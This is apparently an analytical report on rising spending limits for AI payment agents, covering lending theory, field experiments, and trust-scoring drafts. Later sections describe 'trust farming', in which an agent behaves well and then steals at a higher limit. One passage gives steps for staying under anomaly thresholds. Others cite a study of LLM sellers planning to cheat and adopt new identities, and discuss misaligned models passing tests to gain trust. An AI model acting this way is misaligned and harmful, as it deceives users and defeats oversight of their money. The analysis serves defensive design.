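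If a defaulter can start again with a lender who doesn't know about it, what the borrower loses is only the difference between the old credit and the new. Suppose the borrower in the example above could get another card, worth $20 per period for the first three periods and $50 after that. Defaulting would then cost the borrower

$30 × (0.95 + 0.95² + 0.95³) ≈ $81

The lender could safely lend only about $81 instead of $950. If the new card were worth $50 from the start, the borrower would lose nothing by defaulting.

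Lenders as a group have another reason to start small, which is to deter borrowers from defaulting and moving to a new lender. Ghosh and Ray (2023) study partnerships in which someone who cheats can leave and find a new partner. If every partnership begins with little cooperation and builds up gradually, the cheater has to go through the slow early stage again. But two new partners might prefer to skip that stage, and if everyone did so, the penalty for cheating would disappear. Ghosh and Ray find that uncertainty about how patient a partner is can solve this problem, because it gives each pair its own reason to start slowly.

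### Why the size of the loan should grow

The loans in Diamond's model never grow, so it explains why a good record becomes valuable but not why a lender would raise a limit. In other models, the lender chooses the amount. In Joel Sobel's 1985 model, the lender doesn't know whether the borrower is a friend or an enemy who may default, and the loans grow gradually.

*Starting small in project choice* (Hua and Watson, 2022) develops the idea in a more general model. In lending terms, the lender sets how much is at stake in each period by choosing a level between 0 and 1. If the borrower cooperates, both sides earn money in proportion to the level, and the relationship continues. If the borrower betrays the lender, the borrower takes a larger sum, the lender loses money and the relationship ends. Only the borrower knows how large the gain from betrayal is.

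Suppose cooperation at the full level earns the borrower $1 per period, and δ is again 0.95. Permanent cooperation is then worth

$1 ÷ (1 − 0.95) = $20

A borrower who could gain no more than $20 by betraying the lender at the full level can remain trustworthy indefinitely, but one who could gain $25 will betray the lender at some point. Even if the level stayed at one half forever, the second borrower would choose betrayal, because it would be worth $12.50 and cooperation only $10.

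In this model, a small loan therefore reduces what the lender loses when an untrustworthy borrower doesn't repay, but it doesn't make that borrower trustworthy. The loan size can't rise too quickly, because an untrustworthy borrower might then repay at first in order to take more later. The lender has to weigh the benefit of exposing these borrowers while loans are small against the delay in giving good borrowers larger loans.

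The lender may also be tempted to abandon a slow schedule and move straight to the full amount once a few good payments have given it more confidence in the borrower. But borrowers who expect this will adjust their behavior from the start. Watson (1999), in *Starting small and renegotiation*, looks for schedules that two partners would not want to change partway through, and finds that a strong version of this requirement leaves only one outcome, in which they start small. Watson's *Starting Small and Commitment* (2002) instead looks for the outcomes that serve the partners best. In these, the partners still generally start small, but untrustworthy ones reveal themselves quickly.

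In both of Watson's papers, good partners can eventually cooperate even if each initially thinks the other is probably bad. Hua and Watson find a similar result for a lender who faces many types of borrower, with the level rising gradually to its maximum.

This is more hopeful than Diamond's model, in which lending can stop if too many borrowers are risky. Suppose only 20% of borrowers are reliable and the rest default half the time. A lender would expect 60% of its loans to be repaid and would need to charge about 67% interest to break even. If safe projects earn less than that, reliable borrowers can't afford the loans, and lending stops. The difference is probably that loans in Diamond's model are fixed at $1. A lender that can offer ten cents instead risks only a tenth as much to find out who repays.

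### Experiments with real borrowers

Data from card issuers can't show whether rising limits cause people to repay, because issuers choose whose limits to raise. Customers with higher limits may repay more only because the issuer picked reliable customers. Two field experiments avoid this problem by assigning loan terms or conditions at random.

*Observing Unobservables* (Karlan and Zinman, 2009) describes an experiment with a large consumer lender in South Africa. The lender mailed loan offers to about 58,000 former clients, with interest rates set at random. After clients accepted, some learned that they would pay a lower rate than the letter had offered. Some also learned that they could get favorable rates on future loans if they stayed in good standing.

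Clients learned of the reward for good repayment only after agreeing to borrow, so any effect on repayment had to come from a change in their behavior. If the letter had advertised the reward, it might have attracted more careful borrowers.

Karlan and Zinman found strong evidence that borrowers responded to the terms of their loans, and roughly estimated that this accounted for 13% to 21% of defaults. They found weaker evidence that higher rates attracted riskier people, but the clients had all borrowed from the lender before, so it had already had a chance to screen them.

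Borrowers in the experiment repaid more when future credit became more valuable, which supports the right side of the repayment condition. But the reward was cheaper credit, not a larger loan. A higher limit also increases the amount a borrower can keep by defaulting, and the experiment didn't test whether the incentive would still work in that case.

Giné, Goldberg and Yang (2012), in *Credit Market Consequences of Improved Personal Identification*, studied farmers in Malawi who applied for loans to buy seed and fertilizer for growing paprika. A lender there could threaten to refuse defaulters future loans, but it had no reliable way to recognize one who reapplied under another name.

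The researchers randomly chose some groups of farmers to have their fingerprints taken when they applied for loans. Farmers in both these and the comparison groups heard a presentation on why a good credit history mattered. Among the farmers with the highest predicted risk of default, fingerprinting raised repayment rates by about 40%. It had no effect on the rest, most of whom presumably would have repaid anyway.

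Fingerprinting made it harder to default and start again, so borrowers who defaulted stood to lose more future credit. The result also shows that lenders can't rely on this incentive unless they can connect borrowers to their past loans. It is weaker evidence about loan size, because farmers weren't randomly assigned to growing or constant loans, and the riskiest farmers responded to fingerprinting partly by borrowing less, which may have made their loans easier to repay.

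Laboratory games come closer to testing rising stakes, though they don't involve real loans. Hua and Watson describe three such studies. In one, by Andreoni, Kuhn and Samuelson (2019), players could choose the stakes in each of two rounds, and they started small to achieve cooperation. In another, Kartal, Müller and Tremewan (2019) varied the available stakes in a longer game. Even when players had good reason to distrust each other, they built trust if they could start small and raise the stakes gradually.

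In the third study, Ye and colleagues (2020) set the stakes for the players and found that groups cooperated more when the stakes started small and rose gradually. But the result of their game depends on the least cooperative member of the group, so it mainly tests whether people can coordinate. A borrower who can keep $1,320 by not repaying faces a stronger temptation than those players did.

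## Do any agent payment systems raise limits after good conduct?

A few small lenders offer larger loans to AI agents that repay, and one draft specification would raise an agent's spending limits as its record improves. The large payment systems mostly publish limits that stay fixed unless a person changes them.

### The main payment systems

None of AP2's payment conditions raises a limit automatically, and the figures in a mandate can't change once the user has signed it. If the design studio wanted its agent's budget to grow from $500 to $1,000 after ten good purchases, it would normally have to sign a new mandate. It could instead define its own condition with that rule, but other companies would have to support it, and somebody would have to keep a record of the purchases.

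Limits are also fixed amounts in Visa's developer guide, Mastercard's Verifiable Intent and the Agentic Commerce Protocol's payment tokens. An agent can ask Visa to change its limit, but the request has to describe a check of the user's identity, not the agent's past purchases. On Mercury's cards, a human has to change the limit.

Issuers may still raise limits in ways they don't publish. They approve charges partly with private risk models, so an issuer could accept larger or more unusual charges from an agent with a good history. AP2 allows for this, because a payment mandate can include "risk signals" that the trusted surface collected when the user approved the mandate. But users can't plan around an unpublished rule, and outsiders can't test it.

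A credit card's limit can already rise, but this depends on the user's record rather than the agent's. *AI Powered Credit Limit Decisions for Revolving Credit* (Bousoulas and Grassitelli, 2025) explores how Advanzia Bank, where both authors work, could adjust cardholders' limits with reinforcement learning, in which software learns from the results of its decisions. The software would be trained to maximize the bank's profit.

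An agent's cap applies within this credit limit. Suppose the studio has a credit limit of $5,000 and gives its agent a budget of $500 a month. If the issuer raises the credit limit to $8,000 because the studio pays its bills, the agent can still spend only $500 a month. Without a budget, the amount the agent could spend would rise from $5,000 to $8,000, even if nobody had checked whether it bought the right things.

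Some companies raise spending caps automatically for their own customers. LLM Gateway's *Trust Tiers* describes daily and monthly caps that rise with the age of an organization's account or its lifetime usage. The company, which provides access to AI models, wants to limit abuse by new accounts, such as testing stolen cards. But these caps cover what an organization spends with LLM Gateway, not what its agents pay others.

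A limit can also rise because time has passed. India's UPI, a national system for instant bank payments, has commonly held newly registered users to 5,000 rupees for the first 24 hours. The delay gives an account holder time to notice that a thief has registered, but the limit then rises even if the user has made no payments. UPI Circle, which lets one person pay from another's account, launched in 2024 with a low, fixed limit of 15,000 rupees a month on payments made without individual approval.

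### Limits that a person raises

FluxaPay advises users to set low limits for new agents and relax them as trust builds, but the user decides when. A new limit takes effect immediately and does not reset the month's running total. If an agent has spent its full $50 and the user raises the limit to $80, the agent has $30 left. The user can also approve just the next payment and leave the limit at $50, which is safer if the purchase is unusual.

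Rain, which provides cards and stablecoin payments to businesses, also leaves changes to an agent's limits to a person. The Paypers (2026) reports that Rain's Agent Control Layer, announced in June, lets a business restrict the recipients, amounts, frequency and timing of an agent's transfers, and that only a human administrator can change those restrictions.

A person can consider whether the agent needs a higher limit, which a rule based on past payments can't do. But people may raise a limit too soon, for example after one or two good purchases, which Visa's benchmark showed to be weak evidence.

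Amazon's payment service for agents sets a spending limit for each agent's session. HKU SPACE AI Hub's *How t54 built a trust layer with Amazon Bedrock AgentCore payments* explains that an agent that reaches this limit stops and can't refill or recreate the session. The service can use a trust score from another company, t54, but the score rates the seller. A low score blocks a payment but doesn't change the agent's limit.

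### A draft with five trust levels

The clearest rule for raising an agent's spending limits comes from Sharif (2026), in *Trust Scoring and Identity Verification for Autonomous AI Agent Payment Transactions*, an Internet-Draft whose version 01 is dated 26 August 2026. In this design, a service called the trust authority gives each agent a score from 0 to 100. The score determines its level, and the level determines its limits:

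| Level | Score | Limit per payment | Limit per day | Minimum time before the next level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L0 | 0–19 | $0 | $0 | None |
| L1 | 20–39 | $10 | $50 | 7 days |
| L2 | 40–59 | $100 | $500 | 14 days |
| L3 | 60–79 | $1,000 | $5,000 | 30 days |
| L4 | 80–100 | $50,000 | $200,000 | – |

The waits add up to 51 days, so no new agent can reach L4 sooner. The daily limit uses a rolling 24-hour window.

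The score starts with the average of five others, each also from 0 to 100:

- *Code attestation* measures whether someone has verified the agent's code against its declared specification.
- *Execution success rate* is the share of past payments without an anomaly, dispute or reversal.
- *Behavioural consistency* compares the agent's amounts, recipients and timing with its usual pattern.
- *Operational tenure* measures how long the agent has been registered and active.
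- *Anomaly history* falls as the agent has more or worse anomalies.

The trust authority then adds a bonus for good conduct and subtracts a penalty for inactivity:

score = average of the five + bonus − inactivity penalty

Each successful payment, whether $1 or $1,000, adds 0.5 points to the bonus, up to a maximum of 30. The penalty is 2 points for an attempt to exceed the limit, 5 for an anomaly, and 10 for a failed identity check. Three or more anomalies at once carry a 20-point penalty, equal to the bonus from 40 successful payments.

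Suppose the studio's agent has scores of 100, 100, 70, 20 and 100. The average is 78, which puts the agent in L3. Four successful payments raise that to 80, and if the agent has spent 30 days at L3, it can move to L4. Its daily limit then rises from $5,000 to $200,000.

The fortyfold increase in the limit from L3 to L4 is much larger than the lending example in the previous section would justify. If the trust authority accepted the same expected loss at both levels, the chance of misuse would have to fall to one fortieth. In that example, three clean periods reduced the chance of default from 10% to 1.5%, less than a sevenfold fall. Sharif gives no data on losses to support the increase.

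### Problems in the draft

The penalty for inactivity doesn't work as described. In the draft, an agent that makes no payment for 90 days loses 30 points and "effectively drops to L0". But an agent with a score of 80 would fall to 50, which is L2, and could still spend $500 a day. One with a score of 100 would fall only to L3. Only an agent that scored below 50 before the penalty would reach L0.

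The penalty also disappears when the agent becomes active again. If one payment counts as activity, the studio's agent could make a small payment under the L2 limit and return to a score of 80. Sharif doesn't specify whether it would then have to repeat the waits. The rule could therefore restore the old limit just when a forgotten agent starts spending again, which is when an inactivity rule ought to protect the user.

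An agent may also lose points for using its new limit. A payment of more than five times the agent's historical average counts as an anomaly. Suppose an agent has averaged $8 at L1 and moves to L2, where the limit is $100. It would then lose 5 points for a $45 purchase, as many as it earns from ten successful payments. This rule may give some protection against a sudden large theft, but it also penalizes an honest agent whose user trusts it with a larger purchase.

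Making more than ten payments within a minute also counts as an anomaly. At ten payments a minute, the studio's agent would need almost 17 hours to pay for its 10,000 photograph labels, even though they cost only $20 in total.

Sharif doesn't explain how to calculate the five scores either. One trust authority might give 20 points for a month of activity and another might give 60. This would change the final score by 8 points, enough to put the same agent in L3 with one authority and L4 with the other.

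The daily limit also depends on an up-to-date spending total, but the trust authority must not be in the critical path of a payment. If the authority is unavailable, shops may rely on their stored copy of an established agent's trust level. Two shops could then each let an L3 agent spend $5,000, because neither would know about the other's payments. This is an inference from the draft's rules for outages.

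### Standing and use

The Internet Engineering Task Force, which develops internet standards, has not adopted the draft as a standard. Sharif hopes to put it on the standards track, but when Sharif submitted version 00 in March 2026, it was an individual draft outside any publication stream. Version 00 had the same levels and waits. Version 01 expires on 27 February 2027 unless a newer one replaces it.

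Sharif's company, CyberSecAI, has built the scoring system into a product called AgentPass, but its public materials don't apply the levels consistently. In the demonstration in AgentPass' *We built the credit check for AI agents*, a new agent gets a score of 65 and is placed at L1. Under the draft, 65 is L3, which has a limit of $1,000 per payment instead of L1's $10. The agent then tries to pay a sanctioned Russian bank, and its score falls to about 40. In the demonstration this puts it at L0, where an agent can't spend anything, but under the draft that score is L2.

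The AgentPass software package uses the draft's levels. Developers can evaluate it for free, but they need a commercial licence, from £25,000 a year, to use it in a live product. The demonstration uses real sanctions data, but its Mastercard risk check runs in a test environment and its sample shop takes test payments. Neither the demonstration nor the package listing gives customer numbers. The demonstration shows that the software can run, but it is not evidence that companies use it to set agents' limits.

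Other developers have proposed similar scores. MnemoPay's developers say their payment tool for agents adjusts an agent's limits according to its successful payments, disputes and compliance with spending rules. *agent FICO*, named after a common US credit score, proposes a scale from 0 to 850, with full access to payments at 750 or above. It counts only the last 30 days, so older misconduct would not affect the score. *AGTP Trust and Verification Specification* (Hood, 2026), another individual Internet-Draft, attaches a behaviour score to an agent's identity, but uses it to decide how to route the agent's requests rather than to set spending limits.

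### Loans to agents

Some companies lend money to agents directly, so they can lose their own money if an agent doesn't repay.

Clawloan and Moloc both raise their lending limits as agents repay. Clawloan's *Agent Documentation* describes stablecoin loans of up to seven days, without collateral or human approval. An agent might borrow $2 to pay for an AI model, complete a task for a customer, and repay the loan from the fee it earns. Moloc runs on a test network, where tokens have no real value.

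| Successful repayments | Clawloan limit | Moloc limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | $10–$50 | $10 |
| 5–49 | $100–$500 | $10 |
| 50–99 | $100–$500 | $50 |
| 100–199 | $100–$500 | $150 |
| 200–499 | $100–$500 | $350 |
| 500 or more | $100–$500 | $750 |

Clawloan also offers at least $1,000 to "trusted" agents that it has verified. According to its documentation, the agent's owner sets the limits and a smart contract enforces them based on repayment history, so it is unclear how much of the rule is automatic.

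The low first limit doesn't make these loans safe for the lender. At Clawloan's highest stated rate of 8% a year, a $50 loan earns about 8 cents in a week:

$50 × 8% × 7 ÷ 365 ≈ $0.08

Lenders would need the interest from about 650 such loans to cover one $50 default. They also receive 5% of the agent's profit, which could be worth more than the interest, but only if the agent earns something and reports it honestly.

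Floe's *Agent Operators* describes a more cautious design, in which an agent deposits stablecoins and borrows up to 95% of their value. Floe reports more than 3,000 secured credit lines and no defaults or losses. This is weak evidence that agents are reliable borrowers, because an agent that deposited $10,000 and borrowed $9,500 would lose $500 if it defaulted and forfeited its deposit. Floe promises that a good repayment record "will unlock" larger loans, eventually up to 150% of the deposit for qualified agents. A $10,000 deposit would then support a $15,000 loan, and Floe would rely on the agent's expected income to cover the other $5,000.

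Karma describes a similar project called Clawrence, which also runs on a test network. Agents deposit a form of ether and can borrow more as their credit score improves. The score depends on whether they repaid earlier loans and how long they held them, and it falls over time. Clawrence publishes the score in a shared registry where other lenders can see it.

ClawCredit, t54's credit line for x402 payments, may raise an agent's limit as the agent builds a history of payments and repayments. The first limit depends on a review of the agent's code, prompts and past sessions. Registration requires an invitation. ClawHub, a directory of add-ons for agents, flagged the *Claw Credit* listing as suspicious and told users to review its security scan first.

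### Whose record counts

For now, a human has to repay ClawCredit, so the repayment record shows whether the user pays, not whether the agent spends well. If an agent spends $20 a week on useless data and the user always pays the bill, the agent's limit could still rise.

Sharif's payment score is based more directly on the agent's purchases, but it too can count a bad purchase as a success if nobody notices the problem. For example, a duplicate charge of $0.001 that no one disputes could raise the bonus by half a point. Often nobody checks whether a purchase went well, whereas a lender knows when a loan is due.

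It also isn't obvious what counts as the same agent. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) distinguishes between a running copy of an agent, its code and model, and the person or company it acts for. It requires copies running at the same time to have separate identities. If the studio starts 20 copies of one agent, they could build 20 separate records, even though they have the same software and probably the same faults.

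Judging the software instead would provide evidence faster. If 20 copies each make 50 payments, that gives 1,000 payments to judge by. But those payments are less informative than 1,000 loans to different people, because one bad update could make all 20 agents fail at once. Agents that share a record therefore need to share a spending limit too. Sharif requires a daily limit across all of a developer's agents, but doesn't give a figure.

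Model updates are harder to handle, because the agent may keep its name and signing key while its behaviour changes. Chen and colleagues found that Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests to pay twice, while Claude Sonnet 5.5 accepted all nine. A studio that switched from Opus to Sonnet to save money would have a much less careful buyer, but the agent's record would stay the same.

Even a new version of the same model can behave differently. Claude Fable 5.1 passed 20 of the 26 adversarial tasks and Fable 5.2 passed 25, so the older version's record wouldn't have been a good guide to the newer one.

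In Sharif's design, replacing an agent's signing key must not reset its score, which makes sense because a new key doesn't change how the agent chooses purchases. The draft has no similar rule for replacing the agent's model. A new model might lower the code attestation score, but that score is only a fifth of the average. If it fell from 100 to 0, an agent with a total score of 85 would drop to 65 and could still spend $5,000 a day.

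A full reset after every update would be safer, but would often leave a good agent with a low limit. With updates every 60 days, the agent would need at least 51 days to return to L4 and would spend at most nine days there. A more practical rule would reduce the limit after an update, then restore it once the new version had passed a set of tests. Changes to the agent's instructions or tools could require the same tests, since they can also affect what it buys.

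### Testing before the agent spends

Chen and colleagues recommend basing a model's spending authority on its test results, but they don't suggest dollar limits for particular scores. A payment company would still have to decide how much a model with good results may spend.

Testing can expose a fault that ordinary purchases rarely reveal. Suppose one payment in 100 involves a seller that asks for money twice, and an agent falls for half of these requests. It then makes a mistake in 0.5% of its payments. The chance that it makes 60 payments without a mistake, enough for the full bonus in Sharif's design, is

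0.995⁶⁰ ≈ 74%

About three quarters of such agents would earn the full bonus without anyone discovering the fault. If a tester gave the same agent 26 separate requests to pay twice, it would almost certainly fail at least one.

Tests are also easy to repeat after an update. Running all 80 payment tasks again with Sonnet would cost about $35, while building a new record takes weeks and puts the user's money at risk.

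The three models that passed 79 of the 80 payment tasks could still fail about 7% of similar tasks, since the 95% confidence interval for each model's success rate runs from 93% to 100%. That failure rate may be acceptable for purchases of a tenth of a cent, but not for payments of $50,000.

The tests may also leave out what matters to a particular user. A model can resist every dishonest seller in a benchmark and still buy cartridges that don't fit the studio's printer. The studio would learn that from the agent's actual purchases if someone checked what arrived.

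## Would a rising limit hold against an agent that behaves well to gain trust?

Some credit card holders repay their lender for years just to get a higher limit, then spend all of it and disappear. Lenders call this build-then-defraud strategy bust-out fraud. Their experience suggests that AI agents could do the same if companies raised agents' limits in the same way.

### Bust-out fraud

Many of these fraudsters use a synthetic identity, which combines invented details with real ones, such as a child's Social Security number. According to the Federal Reserve's *Detecting Synthetic Identity Fraud in the U.S. Payment System* (2019), they make small purchases and pay them off for months or sometimes years to get higher limits.

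The Federal Reserve cites an industry estimate that synthetic identity fraud cost US lenders $6 billion in 2016, or 20% of their credit losses, with an average loss of $15,000 per case. TransUnion's *How to Prevent Bust-Out Fraud and Synthetic Identity Risk* estimates that bust-outs on bank cards cause $1 billion in losses a year. The two figures measure different things, since some people bust out under their real names. Both are rough because TransUnion sells fraud detection and lenders often record a bust-out as an ordinary unpaid debt.

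The loss can exceed the limit. In one of the Federal Reserve's examples, a fraudster has spent $20,000 and "repays" it from a fake bank account. The lender makes the $20,000 available again before the payment clears, and the fraudster spends that too, for a total of $40,000.

Lenders have several defences, each with a weakness:

- They compare an applicant's name and birth date with government records. This doesn't stop someone who uses their real identity.
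- They look for accounts that share a phone number, address or device. Honest family members may share these too.
- They treat a short credit history as a warning sign, which can exclude recent immigrants.
- They monitor accounts for unusual spending. By the time a bust-out looks unusual, some of the money may be gone.

Fraudsters are hardest to detect while they are still repaying. Lenders had written off fewer than 30% of accounts with likely synthetic identities, according to TransUnion figures that the Federal Reserve cites. The remaining accounts looked normal, and some may have belonged to legitimate customers.

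### When a clean record proves nothing

*A Theory of Credibility* (Sobel, 1985) studies someone who must decide whether to trust a person with unknown motives. That person can show they are reliable only through their actions, so they benefit from building a reputation through good behaviour. In some situations, it is then in their interest to "cash in" on that reputation.

This undermines the earlier lending example, in which 200 of the 1,000 borrowers were unreliable. The lender learned from their defaults:

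reliable share = 80% ÷ (80% + 20% × q)

Here q is the chance that an unreliable borrower still has a clean record. In each period, half of the unreliable borrowers with clean records defaulted, so after three periods q had fallen to one in eight and the reliable share of borrowers with clean records had risen to 97%. But if the 200 unreliable borrowers imitate the reliable ones perfectly, q stays at 1 and the reliable share stays at 80%, however long the lender waits.

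A lender that didn't know this would still raise the limit to $1,320. When the imitators defaulted, the expected loss per borrower would be

20% × $1,320 = $264

instead of the $20 the lender had accepted. For all 1,000 borrowers, the loss would be $264,000. To keep the expected loss at $20 in the period when the imitators default, the lender would need a limit of $100, which is half its original starting limit.

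Suppose only 20 of the 200 borrowers imitate reliable ones, and the other 180 default half the time as before. If the 20 default together at the $1,320 limit, the expected loss in that period is about $49 per remaining borrower, more than twice what the lender planned for.

The rising limit also gives an imitator a reason to delay stealing. Suppose a dollar in the next period is worth 95 cents today. Taking $200 immediately is worse than waiting one period for $360, which is worth $342 today. Waiting is also better at $360 and at $680. Once the limit stops rising, the imitator has no reason to wait for a larger theft.

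### The exposure under Sharif's draft

Sharif's draft, which bases spending limits on an agent's trust score, calls this attack "trust farming". An agent makes many small, legitimate payments to raise its score, then makes one large fraudulent payment at the higher limit.

The draft's main defence is the minimum wait at each level. If the agent spends its full daily limit throughout, the totals are:

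| Level | Minimum wait | Daily limit | Most the agent can spend during the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 7 days | $50 | $350 |
| L2 | 14 days | $500 | $7,000 |
| L3 | 30 days | $5,000 | $150,000 |
| Total | 51 days | | $157,350 |

At L4, if the account holds enough money, the agent can spend $200,000 in one day, more than in all 51 days before it.

An attacker could reach L4 by spending far less than $157,350. Sixty successful payments earn the full bonus of 30 points, so an agent whose five other scores average 50 would reach the 80 points required. At $1 each, those payments cost $60, and the attacker could make some of them to an accomplice.

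The draft has defences besides the anomaly rules and the shared developer limit described earlier. Payments between agents from the same developer earn no bonus. Three payments within an hour also count as an anomaly if each exceeds 85% of the cap. L4 agents face "mandatory enhanced auditing", which Sharif doesn't define.

A careful attacker could stay just within the anomaly rules. Suppose an agent has averaged $500 per payment when it reaches L4. It could then make 80 payments of $2,500, exactly five times its average. At the permitted rate of ten a minute, it could steal $200,000 in about eight minutes. If it made the payments during its usual hours to an accomplice it had paid before, none of the published thresholds would flag the theft. Its score for consistent behaviour might fall, but the draft doesn't specify how quickly.

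Sharif acknowledges that the draft doesn't fully mitigate the risk of a patient attacker reaching L4 by operating legitimately for 60 days or more, but argues that doing so may cost more than the fraud would bring in. That could be true of an attacker who has to run a real business, but it is doubtful for one who can reach L4 with $60 of payments.

Sharif also estimates that someone would probably detect the theft before an L4 agent took more than $200,000, assuming detection within a day. If the user didn't notice for a weekend, the agent could take $400,000 or more within its limit.

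### How agents differ from borrowers

The threat of losing credit can make even a selfish borrower repay, but an AI agent may have no use for future access to money. If so, the threat of losing that access won't deter it, whatever the limit.

The company behind the agent may still want future business. *Tempting the Agent* (Gatta, Naviglio and Tarantelli, 2026) models the choice between keeping that business and stealing, for agents that sell services. A better and longer record brings an agent more business, but at any point the agent, or whoever controls it, can take part of the money entrusted to it and start again with a poor record. Staying honest is more profitable only if the old identity is worth more than the stolen money plus the new start, minus the cost of starting again.

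In this model, a better reputation increases both what the agent stands to lose and what it can steal. A rising limit does the same, so a better record doesn't necessarily make theft less likely.

Starting again with a fake reputation can be very cheap. In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) studied ERC-8004, a system for publishing agents' identities and ratings on blockchains. The median cost of fabricating or destroying a reputation was less than six cents on each of the three blockchains. They found signs of coordinated fake reviewing among 59.2% to 90.6% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain. On the Base blockchain, removing the suspect reviews left 86.8% of rated agents with no valid feedback.

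ERC-8004 doesn't set spending limits, but if a wallet company raised limits based on these ratings, attackers could buy a higher limit for pennies. Sharif's draft is safer in this respect because it links each agent to a developer, though an attacker could still try to register as several developers.

Some evidence suggests that AI models plan this kind of betrayal without being told to. *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (2026) tested language models as sellers in a simulated market where buyers could judge them only by reputation. When researchers probed the models' intentions, every seller planned to cheat near the end of the game. In 63.4% of cases, the models also showed an intention to escape a bad reputation by returning under a new identity.

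These figures describe sellers' plans in a simulation, so they don't show how often a purchasing agent would steal from its user. But they suggest that companies shouldn't assume a model will keep behaving well when its incentives change.

An honest agent can also be taken over after its limit rises. A thief who steals the agent's key gets its good record without waiting 51 days. Sharif suggests looking for logins from new locations, which may catch a stolen key. That check probably wouldn't catch planted text that makes the agent misuse its own authority, because the payments would come from the usual computer. Zhang and colleagues warn that giving agents the power to pay makes such attacks more damaging.

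Finally, agents that run the same model can fail together. Suppose 1,000 borrowers each have a 1.5% chance of defaulting on $1,320, independently of one another. The lender can expect about 15 defaults and a loss of $19,800. With 1,000 copies of one model, there might instead be a 1.5% chance that a shared fault makes all of them lose the full amount:

1,000 × $1,320 = $1,320,000

The average loss is the same $19,800, but it comes as a rare loss of $1.32 million after a long run of clean periods.

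### Three ways an agent with a good record can turn

An agent's record means something different depending on who causes the theft:

| Cause | What the good record shows | Would losing access deter the theft? |
|---|---|---|
| Dishonest developer | The developer was willing to wait | Yes, if the developer wants future business and can't easily start again |
| Compromised agent | The agent was reliable before the attack | No, because the attacker can move on to another agent |
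| Misaligned model | The model behaved well at lower limits | Only if the model's own goals require continued access |

The dishonest developer most resembles a bust-out fraudster. A firm might sell shopping agents, let them buy honestly for two months, and then have them send customers' money to a shop the firm secretly owns. Checking the developer's identity helps because customers can then sue the company, and its owner will find it harder to return under another name.

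A compromised agent's earlier good behaviour was genuine, but the record doesn't show how well the developer protects its keys or whether the agent resists planted text. A rising limit makes established agents more attractive targets, since one stolen L4 key is worth as much per day as 4,000 stolen L1 keys.

A misaligned model pursues a goal that neither its developer nor its user intended. The developer may be honest and the keys secure, so checks on either would find nothing wrong. Sharif's draft does not include the model itself among its four types of adversary, which are an outside attacker, a compromised developer, a malicious developer and a compromised trust authority.

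Testing before deployment is also weaker against such a model. The payment benchmarks can expose a model that falls for a duplicate charge, but a model that behaves well to gain trust could behave well in the tests too. If copies of it all respond to the same limit, they might also start stealing at the same time.

### Slower increases

*ATTP* (Sharif, 2026), a related draft from June, keeps the same dollar limits but requires longer waits of one, 7, 30 and 90 days. An agent needs at least 128 days and 625 successful actions to reach L4. After each promotion, it must run under its old limits for another day. Several anomalies at once drop an L4 agent to L2 immediately.

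ATTP was meant to replace the March version of the payment draft, but in August Sharif published a new version of that draft with the shorter waits. So it is unclear which schedule a developer should follow.

The longer schedule gives users more time to discover a compromised agent or an ordinary fault. It adds little protection against a patient attacker, who could make the required payments for about $1 each. L4 also requires the person or company responsible for the agent to vouch for it, but a dishonest developer would vouch for its own agent.

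In *Starting Small and Commitment*, untrustworthy partners reveal themselves quickly, while the stakes are low. A thief who cares only about the stolen money will do the same only if the limit rises so slowly that he gains nothing by waiting. If a dollar next period is worth 95 cents to him now, the limit can grow by at most about 5% per period. Going from $200 to $1,320 would then take 39 periods instead of three. At 99 cents, it would take about 190. Honest users would have to wait just as long, and their agents' models would probably change many times before then.

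### A shared cap and a permanent ceiling

A shared cap per developer stops an attacker from multiplying a limit by creating more agents. In Sharif's example, 100 agents could together spend $5,000 a day at L1 and $20 million a day at L4.

The cap is hard to set, however. A shared cap of $200,000 a day would leave a developer's 10,000 customers an average of $20 each. A higher cap would suit an honest developer but let a dishonest one steal more. The cap also doesn't cover a fault in a model that many developers use, since all their customers could lose money while each developer stayed within its cap.

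*AgentCity* (2026), a design for economies of AI agents, instead makes new identities expensive. Each agent, honest or not, has to deposit 10% of the task's value, so someone who wants ten fake agents for a $1,000 task has to lock up $1,000.

A permanent ceiling is simpler. If the studio can afford to lose $1,000 and might take two days to notice a theft, it can set a ceiling of $500 a day that stays fixed however well the agent behaves. The agent's limit could start at $50 a day and rise to $500 as it builds a good record. The ceiling works equally well against a dishonest developer, a thief and a misaligned model, because the studio doesn't have to predict which one it faces.

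The drawback is that a good agent never becomes fully independent. A person would always have to approve a $900 printer, even after the agent had made sensible purchases for years.

### Delayed settlement and escrow

Delaying payments gives the user time to cancel them. Suppose an agent starts stealing $500 a day and the studio stops it after five days. Without a delay, the studio loses $2,500. If every payment waits three days before it becomes final, the studio can cancel the last three days' payments and loses only $1,000:

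$500 × (5 − 3) = $1,000

The delay helps only if somebody checks the payments in time. Sellers also have to wait for their money, and many won't deliver until they have it. A three-day delay would defeat the purpose of paying automatically for a $0.002 photo label that takes a second to produce.

The same idea could apply to the agent's record. A system could count a payment as successful only after the time for disputing it has passed. Stripe allows businesses up to 110 days to dispute a charge on its cards, so under the payment draft an agent could reach L4 while its first payment could still be disputed. Waiting would make the record more reliable but keep a new agent at a low limit for months.

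Escrow adds an outside check to the delay. Gatta and colleagues describe ERC-8183, a proposed standard in which the buyer deposits the money, the seller does the work, and an evaluator decides whether the seller gets paid. This could stop a compromised agent from paying a shop that delivers nothing, as long as the agent doesn't choose the evaluator. But the evaluator costs money, can make mistakes, and might not notice that the studio never needed the item.

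*The Comprehension-Gated Agent Economy* (2026) suggests withholding an agent's payment until someone has verified its work, and penalizing violations. The withheld payment alone may be too small to deter theft. An agent that earns 1% on a $200 purchase would risk only $2 by stealing the $200, so the penalty would have to come from a separate deposit.

### Bonds

A bond is money that the developer deposits and loses if its agent misuses the user's funds. It reduces the gain from stealing, so it can make up for a weak reason to stay honest. The borrower in the earlier example would gain $370 by defaulting at the $1,320 limit, which a $370 bond would remove. *Collateral and Reputation* (2025) similarly finds that a borrower who can pledge an asset has more scope to build a reputation, unless the asset is worth very little or very much compared with the borrower's other income.

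If future access is worth nothing, the bond has to cover the full $1,320. It has to be even larger if the thief might escape detection or lose only part of it:

bond ≥ possible theft ÷ (chance of detection × share of the bond forfeited)

*AgentCity* assumes that cheating has an 80.5% chance of being detected and that the developer then forfeits a third of the bond, so the bond has to be about 3.8 times the profit from cheating to deter it. For one day at L4, that would be about $760,000. If the developer forfeited the whole bond, about $248,000 would be enough.

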